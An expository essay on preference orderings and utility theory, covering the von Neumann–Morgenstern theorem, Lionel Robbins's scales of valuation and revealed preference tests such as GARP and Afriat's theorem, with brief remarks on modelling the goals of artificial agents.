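# Preference orderings as models of goal-directed agents, and what they assume about what agents want

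## Preference orderings, choices and utility functions

A preference ordering is an agent's ranking of its options, in which the agent can compare any two options and the comparisons never run in a circle. Economists use such rankings to describe consumers, and philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires. Researchers who study artificial agents have borrowed them to model what a machine is trying to bring about. The ranking usually appears as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options.

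The word "utility" is misleading because nineteenth-century economists largely used it to mean an amount of pleasure. They held that people prefer one thing to another because it gives them more pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should settle for comparisons. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a way of representing it. An option with high utility, in this later sense, is one that ranks high in the agent's preferences, whether or not the agent enjoys it.

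### Ranking three drinks

The basic relation between an agent's options, such as tea, coffee and milk, is weak preference. The agent weakly prefers $x$ to $y$, written $x \succeq y$, when it finds $x$ at least as good as $y$. It strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, written $x \succ y$, when $x \succeq y$ holds and $y \succeq x$ does not. It is indifferent between them, written $x \sim y$, when $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq x$ both hold. Theorists disagree over whether a preference is a judgement or only a disposition to choose, but the definitions work either way.

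Two conditions turn a heap of comparisons into an ordering:

- Completeness: for any options $x$ and $y$, either $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$.
- Transitivity: if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$.

Completeness requires an agent to compare every pair of options, though it may rank two options equally. This is a mild assumption when the options are drinks, but a strong one when they differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that an agent should have to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and allow a rational agent to leave some pairs unranked, provided that it could rank them all without violating the other conditions.

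Transitivity is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Three drinks make three pairs, and each pair has three possible answers (the first is better, the second is better, or they tie), so there are 27 possible sets of answers. Only 13 of them are transitive. Two of the failures are cycles, such as tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea. The other twelve involve ties, and some of those seem reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between every cup and its neighbour but prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest, so the drinker's preferences do not form an ordering. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with cyclic preferences would pay to trade its way round the cycle, though this argument applies more directly to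 cycles than to cases like the sugar example.

Suppose the agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and tea to milk. We can construct a utility function by giving each drink one point for every drink on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. Tea gets 3, coffee 2 and milk 1. This method works for any finite list with a complete and transitive ranking. If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity $x$ is at least as good as everything that $y$ is at least as good as, so $x$ scores at least as high. If $x$ is strictly better than $y$, it scores higher, because it also gets a point for being at least as good as itself, which $y$ does not get.

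No such recipe exists for the cycle. The numbers would have to satisfy

$$u(\text{tea}) > u(\text{coffee}) > u(\text{milk}) > u(\text{tea}),$$

and no number is greater than itself. Completeness and transitivity are therefore exactly what it takes for a utility function to exist on a finite set. Infinite sets need something more. An agent might rank mixtures of tea and milk by the amount of tea alone, and look at the milk only to break ties. Its ranking is complete and transitive, but if the amounts vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers represents it.

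Any three numbers in the same order would represent the agent's ranking as well as the scores 3, 2 and 1. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares these scores with 100 for tea, 0 for coffee and −8 for milk, which represent the same ranking. Decision theorists call such a utility function ordinal, because only the order of its numbers has meaning. The large gap between 100 and 0 does not mean that the agent cares a great deal about getting tea instead of coffee.

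This becomes a practical problem when outcomes depend on chance. An agent might be offered a choice between a cup of coffee and a fair coin toss that gives tea on heads and milk on tails. On the first set of numbers, the gamble averages 2, the same as coffee. On the second, it averages 46, while coffee is 0. A third set, 3, 2.9 and 1, also preserves the order, but here coffee's 2.9 is higher than the gamble's average of 2. The ranking of the three drinks gives no reason to prefer one of these results over the others.

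### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The remedy is to ask the agent to rank gambles as well as drinks. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) gave the idea the form that most later work uses.

A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, with no negative probabilities and a total of one. Two lotteries combine into a mixture: play the first with probability $\alpha$ and the second with probability $1-\alpha$. In a worked case from Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, one lottery gives three prizes the chances 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Playing the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 yields overall chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is again a lottery. Writing $L$, $M$ and $N$ for lotteries, the four axioms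 are these:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
3. Continuity: if $L \succ M \succ N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$, and some other mixture of them is worse than $M$.
4. Independence: if $L \succ M$, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery $N$, in the same proportion, leaves the first mixture better than the second. If $L \sim M$, the two mixtures tie. (The proportion must leave $L$ and $M$ some weight.)

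Li, who wrote the axioms out for the proof-checking language Lean, states continuity in a way that allows the agent to be indifferent between $L$ and $M$. If $M$ is $L$ itself, the axiom requires that the agent prefer some mixture of $L$ and a worse lottery to $L$. Independence forbids that, so only an agent indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy Li's version of both axioms. The third axiom above avoids this conflict by using strict preferences. Schwarz also lists a fifth axiom, under which the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the plain lottery with the same overall chances. The four-axiom version includes this in the definition of a mixture.

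Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \;\geq\; \sum_x M(x)\,u(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the chance that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $x$. Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent that satisfies the axioms thus ranks every gamble by its expected utility.

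The standard proof constructs utilities from the agent's preferences between lotteries. For any outcome between the best and the worst, continuity (with some help from the other axioms) yields a lottery between best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is defined as the utility of the outcome in between. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a more complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble between best and worst. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between those two outcomes, and the total chance of the best outcome in it is the expected utility of the original lottery. By independence again, the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

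Applied to the drinks, the procedure settles what the bare ranking could not. Set tea at 1 and milk at 0. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a certain cup of coffee and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of tea and a 1/4 chance of milk. Then

$$u(\text{coffee}) = \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Coffee's utility is three quarters of the way from milk's to tea's. The two earlier sets of numbers represented the same ranking, but once lotteries are included, they describe different agents. With 3, 2 and 1, the agent would be indifferent between coffee and a lottery with an even chance of tea or milk. With 100, 0 and −8, it would swap its coffee for a lottery with little more than a 7 per cent chance of tea. The same method can assign utilities outside the original range. If the agent prefers hot chocolate to tea, and is indifferent between tea for certain and an even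 chance of hot chocolate or milk, hot chocolate has utility 2.

The choice of 0 for milk and 1 for tea was arbitrary. If milk were 1 and tea 5, coffee would be 4, still three quarters of the way from milk to tea. Any function $au + b$, with $a$ positive, represents the same preferences over lotteries as $u$, and no other function does. Temperature scales work the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale, but the ratio of two intervals is the same on both. Decision theorists call such a utility function cardinal.

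Cardinal utilities compare one agent's options with each other, but they don't provide a common unit for comparing agents. Two people would have the same utility function if both were indifferent between coffee and the 3/4 lottery and they ranked everything else identically, even if one found tea blissful and milk disgusting while the other barely minded which they got.

### Computing a utility function and acting as if

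The theorem establishes that a utility function exists, but the agent need not store one. Suppose two drinks machines choose between lotteries on a customer's behalf. The first stores the utilities 1, 3/4 and 0, multiplies them by the chances on offer and picks the lottery with the larger total. The second stores no utilities, only an enormous table with an answer for every pair of lotteries. If the table's answers match the first machine's choices, the same utility function represents both machines. They still work differently inside, so changing one stored number in the first would alter its choices across a vast range of lotteries, whereas changing one line of the table would alter a single choice.

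Most decision theorists intend only the weaker, "as if" claim. *Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia article, points out that a rational agent need not have the concept of expected utility, since the theory assesses the results of decision procedures and does not prescribe one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two directions of explanation. Either utilities and probabilities come first and determine what the agent should prefer, or preferences come first and the theorist derives the utilities from them. The mathematics is the same either way, but utilities explain something about the agent only if they come first.

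Moving from the second reading to the first requires the further premise that the function representing the agent's preferences is the agent's true utility function. Schwarz states this premise explicitly, and the proof does not establish it. Such gaps are one reason for caution about basing a whole theory of rational choice on representation theorems, and Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theorems cannot serve as that basis.

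The distinction is easy to miss with artificial agents, because engineers often write down a number for them to maximise. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) states the theorem for such agents, still saying only that they act "as if" they maximise utility. He notes that reinforcement learning, a training method that scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, makes an objective explicit during training. The trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its goal.

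### Bundles of goods and states of the world

Economists commonly treat an option as a bundle of goods, listed by quantity, such as two loads of wood and no bricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this ambiguous, because whether somebody prefers wood to bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Their ranking of goods therefore depends on a ranking of results, which the list leaves out. Some economists have responded by adding a "household production function", which describes what a household can make from its goods, but these functions are very hard to determine.

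Philosophers mostly define preferences over propositions instead, such as the proposition that the house is warm tonight. They commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. In Jeffrey's decision theory, an act is also a proposition, one that the agent can make true. Its desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each would be given the act. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier distinguished states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, from outcomes, which it cares about, and acts, which are rules that assign an outcome to each state. For example, going out without an umbrella gives a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. Savage's agent needs no stated probabilities, because they can be inferred from its preferences. If it would rather stake a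 prize on heads than on tails, it considers heads more likely.

For an artificial agent, Levine suggests that the outcomes may be trajectories, which are complete histories of the world's states and of what the agent observes and does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds for finite sets of trajectories just as it does for drinks, because its axioms apply equally to any kind of option.

The axioms don't specify motive either. The agent in the example may rank tea first for the taste, for the caffeine or because a doctor advised it, and its utilities are 1, 3/4 and 0 in every case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered describing people's motives one of the chief difficulties of economics, and set it aside by assuming that everyone's aim is money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons at all. Writers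 on artificial agents rely on this neutrality. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that its agent maximises expected utility, and says that this assumes nothing about the agent's final goals because it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Such a theory needs another source for what the options are and why the agent prefers one to another. It is an open question how much the theory can then describe, predict or identify about an agent that pursues goals.

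## Robbins's scales of valuation: an agent without specified motives

Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that economists do not need to ask why people rank their options as they do. He presented this as a description of what most economists already did. Reviewers were often hostile, and he rewrote large parts of the argument for the second edition (1935), which gives his fullest account of an agent whose ranking the theorist takes as given.

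As a student, Robbins learned to define economics as the study of the causes of material welfare. According to Howson (2004), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance*, he began to question this definition when he had to lecture army officers on the economics of war and noticed that he was applying economic analysis to a subject his old textbook expressly excluded. Concerts and plays raised the same difficulty. By the end of 1928 he had settled on scarcity as the common factor. People have several ends, and their limited means could serve more than one of them. Economics then applies wherever pursuing one end means giving up another. Robbins wrote that the ends themselves may be noble or base.

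### An order of importance

Robbins called a person's ranking a scale of valuation, and the scale is purely ordinal. He assumed that goods have different uses, that these uses differ in their importance for action, and that in a given situation a person will therefore prefer one use to another and one good to another. He left it to psychologists, "or perhaps even physiologists", to find out why people attach particular values to particular things.

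The Viennese economist Carl Menger drew up tables of this kind in the nineteenth century, and *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) works through a modern version. Robinson Crusoe has three units of water and four uses for it: drinking, cooking, washing and watering his garden. Suppose he ranks the uses in that order and each takes one unit. He drinks, cooks and washes, but leaves the garden unwatered. If he then spills a unit, he gives up washing. The value of a unit of water to him therefore depends on the least important use that his supply still covers, even though he also needs water to survive. We can work this out without knowing why Crusoe ranks washing above watering his garden.

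Robbins thought that most of the theory of value, including people's demand for one good in terms of another and how prices form, followed from rankings like this one. The theory's main postulate, he wrote, is that individuals can arrange their preferences in an order and in fact do so. He considered this too familiar from everyday life to need testing by experiment.

The water example is simpler than most, because each use takes exactly one unit. Robbins also has Crusoe short of wood, which he wants both for a fence and for fires. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, points out that these two ends do not determine what Crusoe should do. Even if he ranks fires above fences, he may be willing to burn one log fewer to close the last gap in the fence. To work out how he will divide the wood, an economist needs to know how he ranks combinations of different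 amounts of fence, fire and wood used up. Economists were already using such rankings, and Mongin concludes that Robbins's talk of ends and means had fallen behind the economics he was describing.

This is a little hard on Robbins, who cited the "indifference systems" of Vilfredo Pareto, John Hicks and Roy Allen, which do rank combinations. He regarded them as refined versions of Menger's lists. But Mongin is right that a list of aims specifies much less than a preference ordering. Two castaways who both want a fence and a fire, and agree on which matters more, could still divide the same pile of wood differently.

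### The quarrel with hedonism

Critics of economics in Robbins's day often attacked its psychology, and several founders of utility theory had given them grounds to do so. William Stanley Jevons introduced his theory of exchange with a theory of pleasure and pain, and Francis Edgeworth wrote of "man as a pleasure machine". If economics rested on this hedonism, it would need rewriting whenever psychologists revised their theories.

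Robbins replied that the theory had never depended on hedonism. His evidence was that economists in Vienna had developed the same theory in parallel without it. Menger's tables showed the importance of different uses, without any assumption about pleasure, and his follower Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk explicitly disowned hedonism.

The law of diminishing marginal utility is a good test of this reply. It holds that each further unit of a good matters less to its owner than the one before. Some writers had tried to derive it from the Weber–Fechner law, a psychological law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of the stimulus. In Crusoe's case, the law follows from his ranking of uses for water and the scarcity of water, whether or not any of his sensations grow weaker. He uses his first unit for drinking, his second for cooking and his third for washing, so each extra unit serves a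 less important use than the last.

The argument shows that economists can do without hedonism, but not that hedonism is false. Crusoe may rank his uses of water by the pleasure they give him, but Robbins's theory would be unaffected, because it takes the ranking as given and leaves its causes open. *Robbins, positivism and the demarcation of economics from psychology* argues that his reasons for separating economics from psychology still have force.

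Robbins's account of where his ideas came from is more open to dispute than his logic. He acknowledged a special debt to the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises and the English economist Philip Wicksteed, who had written of scales of relative valuation. Howson's study of his lecture notes shows that he added the Austrian references to the first edition late, mainly to cite recent literature. Sugden (2009), in *Can Economics be Founded on ‘Indisputable Facts of Experience’*, challenges both the claimed descent from Menger and Wicksteed and the idea that consistent preferences are an indisputable fact.

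### The baker and the trustee

If the scale doesn't specify motives, it should fit people with very different ones. Robbins said that his economic subjects could be pure egoists, altruists, ascetics or sensualists, though they were much more likely to be mixtures of all four.

In Robbins's example, a customer buying bread may care only about the bread and what else the money would buy. But the customer may also care about the baker's happiness, and so keep buying from this baker when a competitor is a little cheaper. Robbins thought economic theory covers this customer too, because the baker's happiness is one of the things the customer ranks. Workers do something similar when they accept lower pay for work they are proud of. Robbins noted that economists since Adam Smith had taught that people choose between occupations by their "net advantages", of which money is only one.

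The baker example also shows how Robbins separated the content of a preference from the motive behind it. The customer's ranking depends on the baker's happiness, so the baker's happiness is part of the content of the customer's preference. The customer's motive might be kindness, loneliness or fear of gossip, and Robbins did not need to know which. His agents therefore have preferences about particular things, which the general theory leaves unspecified and an economist fills in for each case.

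Robbins called economic man, who always buys from the cheapest seller and sells to the highest bidder, an expository device, so the figure doesn't contradict this account. Some proofs are easier if economists assume that a buyer treats the seller purely as a means, and they can drop the assumption once the proof is done. Even during the proof, the assumption doesn't make the buyer selfish. Robbins thought the clearest real case was a trustee rather than the ordinary businessman, who is "a much more complicated fellow". A trustee managing an estate cannot favour a friendly dealer at the estate's expense, and so drives the hardest bargain available, entirely for somebody else's benefit.

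### Predictions from an unspecified scale

Robbins used a small bounty to show what the theory could predict. In his example, a government begins to pay producers a little extra for each unit of an article made under free competition. The producers may care about many things besides income, such as leisure or reputation. If they had already balanced these against income, the payment upsets that balance, and production will tend to rise. A very small payment might have no effect, since people may ignore a change of a penny or twopence and still respond to a shilling. Robbins insisted that the prediction requires only that money play some part in producers' decisions, not that they care about nothing else.

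That is a modest assumption, but it is still about what producers want. The prediction also requires that the bounty not affect their other concerns. A producer who was proud of never taking public money might leave the trade. Robbins's scale could represent that producer, since it can represent anybody, but the prediction would be wrong. So we cannot predict from the ordering alone that output will rise, without knowing at least a little about the things the producers are ranking.

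Robbins also acknowledged that nothing in economic theory makes caviare a good and carrion a nuisance. If a price control keeps herring below the market price, the theory implies that buyers will want more herring than sellers supply. But Robbins mocked the idea of using an elasticity measured in 1907–08 to predict a shortage of two million barrels. He argued that people's valuations have too many different causes to be likely to stay constant. Borrowing a phrase from the economist Richard Strigl, he called valuations and technical facts "the irrational element in our universe of discourse".

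Amos Witztum's *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) argues that an economist who ignores ends in this way implicitly assumes one. By concentrating on how to minimise costs, Robbins suggested that people have the non-neutral aim of maximising their wealth, or at least their means.

Robbins could answer that a cost, in his theory, is whatever end the agent gives up. The loyal customer who pays more than necessary for bread wastes nothing, because the extra money also makes the baker happy. An ascetic may want to get bread with as little trouble as possible without wanting more of it. Witztum partly allows for this reply, since he says that Robbins's approach suggests wealth maximisation "implicitly (though not inherently)".

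Wealth is useful for many ends, so an economist who knows nothing about people's ends may well predict that they will try to get richer, and will often be right. But this prediction rests on what wealth can buy, not on the preference ordering itself, and it fails for anyone who wants to be poor.

Witztum also objects that Robbins assumed competitive prices would coordinate people's actions whatever their ends were, which leaves out coordination by cooperation. Robbins denied that markets necessarily settle into equilibrium and allowed that disturbances could grow, but this does not fully answer the point about cooperation. The objection concerns his theory of markets more than his theory of the agent, because Crusoe has a scale of valuation even though he has nobody to trade with.

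### What "rational" means

In the second edition Robbins asked whether economics also assumes that people are rational, and he distinguished three things the word might mean.

"Rational" sometimes means ethically appropriate, a sense Robbins excluded altogether. In his account, economists take a person's valuations as facts about that person and leave it to others to judge whether they are good.

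It may also mean consistent, in the sense of having transitive preferences. Robbins accepted that parts of economic theory rely on this assumption. Suppose a loaf costs as much as two apples, and a shopper would give up three apples for one more loaf. The shopper can gain by buying a loaf instead of two apples, and can keep gaining this way until the next loaf is worth only two apples to them. Robbins called this rearrangement "internal arbitrage". The standard account of equilibrium assumes that buyers have finished it, which requires all their comparisons to be consistent with one another.

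Comparing every option with every other takes time and attention, and beyond some point the improvement in a person's choices is not worth the effort. Robbins wrote of "the marginal utility of not bothering about marginal utility", and said that economists had taken account of it since Böhm-Bawerk. They could do so formally by allowing a margin of inconsistency between a person's valuations. He also thought that economics could deal with outright contradictions. For example, a government may want consumers to get as much as possible of what they demand while using tariffs to keep out foreign goods they demand, and an economist can still work out what will happen. He treated perfect consistency, like perfect foresight, as a simplifying assumption that helps economists isolate one tendency at a time.

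The remaining sense is purposive, and Robbins needed it because if people had no purposes, there would be no ends for their means to serve, and economics would have no subject. But purposive action need not be consistent. He conceded that people may become more consistent as they become more aware of their purposes, but refused to assume that they were already consistent.

This fits awkwardly with his main postulate, because a person with inconsistent preferences does not have a preference ordering. Robbins cannot hold both that everybody obviously arranges their preferences in an order and that complete consistency may be found only in a "tiny section of conduct". Everyday experience supports only the weaker claim that people compare things and put some ahead of others.

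One way to avoid this problem is to read the scale as describing one situation at a time. Faced with tea, coffee and milk this morning, a person puts one of them first. A circle appears only when an observer combines choices from several mornings, and the person may have changed their mind between them. But a ranking that holds only for this morning is little help in predicting tomorrow's choice. Hands (2009), in *Effective Tension in Robbins' Economic Methodology*, finds tensions in Robbins's book that no single philosophy of science easily reconciles, and argues that they helped the book influence economists.

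Mongin thinks that requiring consistency also introduces value judgements. An economist who knows only some of a client's aims has to fill in the rest of the ranking using principles such as transitivity or the independence axiom, and each of these is arguably a judgement about how one ought to choose. A follower of Robbins might say that they are only rules for avoiding waste, and point to an agent with cyclic preferences, which pays for a series of trades and ends up with what it started with. Mongin replies that this attributes a particular end to the agent, namely not losing money.

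The reply works best against economists who give advice. An economist who predicts that a shopper's choices will be transitive is making a factual claim, which may be false but does not evaluate the shopper. But if the economist repairs a client's circular preferences before recommending a policy, they are treating consistency as a standard the client should meet, and Robbins's defence of consistency as an approximation does not cover that.

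### The economist's own values

Robbins wanted economists, as well as their theory, to be neutral about people's ends. He held that economic science could not determine which ends people ought to pursue, because no statement about what is the case could establish what ought to be. This goes beyond the claim that his scales fit saints and misers alike, since a moralist could use them to describe a miser accurately and then condemn him.

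Mongin accepts that one cannot deduce an "ought" from premises that contain none, but denies that this keeps ethics out of economics. He borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Pigden. One cannot deduce a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, yet nobody infers that zoologists should avoid studying hedgehogs. Likewise, an economist can include value judgements among the premises and reason from them. Whether to do so is a question of method that logic does not settle.

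The earliest critics worried more about what use economists would be. Scarantino shows in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that many of them understood Robbins but disagreed with him. Edwin Cannan, whose definition of economics Robbins had rejected, asked why anyone would pay to hear economists who professed not to know what "better off" meant. Lindley Fraser warned that if economists stopped giving advice, demagogues would give it instead. Ralph Souter pointed out that logic is a science, yet it tells people how they ought to reason.

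Robbins answered that he had never asked economists to keep quiet. He wrote that botany is not aesthetics, but that botanists may have opinions about the layout of gardens. Economists could recommend policies as long as they did not present them as results of economic science. Scarantino notes that Robbins assigned such recommendations to "political economy", which he regarded as openly normative.

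Attempts to recommend policies from individual rankings alone put the dispute to a practical test. Robbins had argued that nobody could test whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, so economists could not scientifically add up the gains and losses from a policy. To avoid such comparisons, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a policy be approved if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Tibor Scitovsky soon showed that a change and its reversal could both pass this compensation test. Ian Little then argued that approving whatever passes is itself a value judgement. Robbins later described the literature on compensation as largely wasted effort. The failure of the compensation test supports him on one point, since even a complete set of everybody's preference orderings did not tell economists what to recommend. Scarantino nonetheless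 considers it undecided whether economics ought to be value-free.

### The case against behaviourism

Robbins refused to discuss motives, but he also came to attack behaviourism, the doctrine that a science of conduct should deal only with what an observer can see. The first edition of his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) read a little like behaviourism, referring to values "in this behaviouristic sense" and saying that different possibilities offer different "stimuli to behaviour". Some reviewers accused him of it. In 1935 he deleted the word "behaviouristic", changed the stimuli to "incentives" and added several pages attacking what he now called a "queer cult".

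The behaviourist argument Robbins had in mind came from economists such as Gustav Cassel. They argued that science should deal only with what people can observe, so economists should study what people buy at what price and discard valuations, which nobody can observe. Scarantino quotes a 1934 article as if Robbins had made this argument himself, but in the second edition almost the same words state the position Robbins is attacking.

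Robbins first replied that nobody could define an end in terms of external behaviour alone. We understand words such as "choice", "preference" and "indifference" through our own experience of choosing and preferring. If economics studies how people use scarce means for various ends, then the ends, which are half of what it studies, are in the mind.

This need not trouble a behaviourist much. A science can use a word without relying on how we came to understand it, and a behaviourist could define an end as, for example, any result a person keeps producing by different routes when obstacles get in the way. Robbins also saw that his opponents could give up his definition of economics and study only prices.

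He therefore argued that even prices depend on the mind, because what people will pay today depends on what they expect to happen tomorrow. Suppose a household buys extra coal in June. It could make the same purchase for either of two reasons: it may expect the price to rise by winter, or it may just feel safer with a full cellar. If news arrives that coal will be cheaper in December, a household trying to save money will stop buying, but one that wants a full cellar may not. An economist who recorded only June's prices and purchases could not predict the difference. Robbins allowed that one could write expectations into a person's scale of preferences, but he asked, "How can we observe what a man thinks is going to happen?" and thought it self-deception to suppose that the scale would then contain only observable facts.

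Savage's later theory suggests a partial answer to that question. An economist could offer the household a contract for December coal at a fixed price and see how much it would pay for the contract. A high offer suggests that the household expects coal to become expensive, but only if it wants to save money. If it wants peace of mind, it might pay just as much while expecting no change in price. The economist still has to assume what the household wants in order to infer what it expects, so Robbins's difficulty remains in another form.

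Robbins thought that none of this made economics less objective. An economist can record that a person values something, and use that fact to explain what the person does, without sharing the valuation. He also thought that purposes are part of the chain of cause and effect, but that some links in the chain are mental and watching behaviour may not be enough to find them.

Robbins therefore left open only why people value what they do. He still needed them to have ends, to compare those ends and to form expectations. This makes his scale a stronger claim than the "as if" reading of utility theory, because he held that valuations come before choices and help to cause them. On his account, the drinks machine that works from a table has no scale of valuation, however well its choices match a customer's. Three years after the second edition, Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of demand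 on observed choices alone.

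## Revealed preference and what a preference is

Robbins located the ranking in the consumer's mind and used it to explain what the consumer bought. In 1938 Samuelson started instead from a record of what somebody buys at various prices, and required only that the choices not contradict each other. From this he hoped to reach the usual conclusions about demand while "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, 2019). Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) suggests that Samuelson's main motive was a widespread belief that utility could not be measured, which made it a shaky foundation for a science.

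The name "revealed preference" dates only from 1948. It doesn't fit the original plan well, because a choice can reveal a preference only if the two are different things. Historians now dispute whether Samuelson ever wanted to abolish preferences, and Guala cites two who doubt that he did. Whatever he intended, an economist could check whether a list of purchases met his requirement.

### Checking purchases for contradictions

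Suppose a shopper buys the bundle $x$ when the bundle $y$ would have cost no more. The shopper could have had $y$ and took $x$, so economists call $x$ "revealed preferred" to $y$. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference is that this never happens in both directions. Write $p \cdot x$ for the cost of $x$ at prices $p$, and let the shopper buy $x$ at prices $p$ and a different bundle $y$ at prices $q$. Then

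$$p \cdot y \leq p \cdot x \;\Longrightarrow\; q \cdot x > q \cdot y.$$

If the shopper could have afforded $y$ when they bought $x$, then they must have been unable to afford $x$ when they bought $y$.

Take two bundles of apples and buns, and two shopping trips on which the prices differ:

| | Cost of 2 apples and 1 bun | Cost of 1 apple and 2 buns |
|---|---|---|
| First trip: apples 1, buns 2 | 4 | 5 |
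| Second trip: apples 2, buns 1 | 5 | 4 |

A shopper who always buys the cheaper bundle spends 4 on each trip. The other bundle would have cost 5, so the purchases don't contradict each other. A shopper who always buys the more expensive bundle violates the axiom. On the first trip, this shopper pays 5 for one apple and two buns, although two apples and one bun would have cost 4. On the second trip, the shopper pays 5 for two apples and one bun, although one apple and two buns would have cost 4.

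The weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time, so it allows some longer cycles. Imagine a customer who has 2 coins a day and buys one drink. On Monday tea costs 2, coffee 1 and milk 3, and the customer buys tea. On Tuesday tea costs 3, coffee 2 and milk 1, and the customer buys coffee. On Wednesday tea costs 1, coffee 3 and milk 2, and the customer buys milk. The customer has picked tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea. Yet no two of these purchases violate the weak axiom, because the customer could not afford tea on Tuesday, coffee on Wednesday or milk on Monday. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cycles by extending the requirement to chains of purchases. Beck credits him with showing that the theory based on choices then has the same implications for demand as the theory based on preferences.

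Samuelson's axiom is also too strict about ties. Somebody who is indifferent between two bundles might buy one today and the other tomorrow at unchanged prices, and the weak axiom counts that as a contradiction. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, does not. Suppose a shopper buys $x_1$ at prices $p_1$, $x_2$ at prices $p_2$ and so on, and each time could have afforded the next bundle in the chain:

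$$p_1 \cdot x_2 \leq p_1 \cdot x_1, \quad p_2 \cdot x_3 \leq p_2 \cdot x_2, \quad \ldots, \quad p_{n-1} \cdot x_n \leq p_{n-1} \cdot x_{n-1}.$$

GARP then requires that $p_n \cdot x_1 \geq p_n \cdot x_n$, which means that the first bundle must not have been cheaper than the last one when the shopper bought the last one. If the two cost the same, the shopper may be indifferent among all the bundles. The customer with the drinks fails this test, because tea was cheaper than milk on Wednesday.

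### Afriat's theorem and a third shopping trip

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases at positive prices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function rationalises it, meaning that each purchase gave the shopper the highest utility available for the money. The function must assign a bundle a higher utility when more of any good is added to it. This is the modern statement of the theorem, as given in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025).

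Without that last condition, or one like it, every list of purchases would pass the test, because a shopper who was indifferent between everything could buy anything. The test therefore has to assume that the shopper would always like more of something, even though the theory is supposed to assume nothing about what people want. Robbins's ascetic, who has enough and leaves money unspent, doesn't fit this assumption unless the economist counts the unspent money, or whatever the ascetic wants instead, as a good.

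The theorem comes with a recipe for building the function. Give each purchase $x_k$ a utility $\phi_k$ and a positive number $\lambda_k$, which represents the value of a little extra money on that trip. If the list satisfies GARP, there are numbers such that, for every pair of purchases,

$$\phi_s - \phi_k \;\leq\; \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x_s - x_k).$$

Roughly, if $x_s$ is better than $x_k$, then on the trip when the shopper bought $x_k$ it must have cost enough extra to account for the difference. The following function then rationalises the list:

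$$U(x) = \min_k \left\{ \phi_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x - x_k) \right\}.$$

For the consistent shopper with the apples and buns, each bundle would have cost 1 more on the other trip. We can therefore set both utilities to 4 and both values of $\lambda$ to 1, since the inequalities only require that $0 \leq 1$. With $a$ apples and $b$ buns, the recipe gives

$$U = \min(a + 2b,\; 2a + b).$$

On the first trip, $a + 2b$ is the cost of the basket, so no basket costing 4 can have a utility above 4, and two apples and a bun have a utility of exactly 4. The same argument holds for the second trip with apples and buns swapped. For the inconsistent shopper, each bundle would have cost 1 less on the other trip. The inequalities then require each bundle to have a lower utility than the other, so they have no solution.

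A more familiar function, $U = ab$, fits the consistent shopper equally well. With 4 to spend, the shopper gets the largest product by spending half on each good. That buys two apples and one bun on the first trip, and one apple and two buns on the second.

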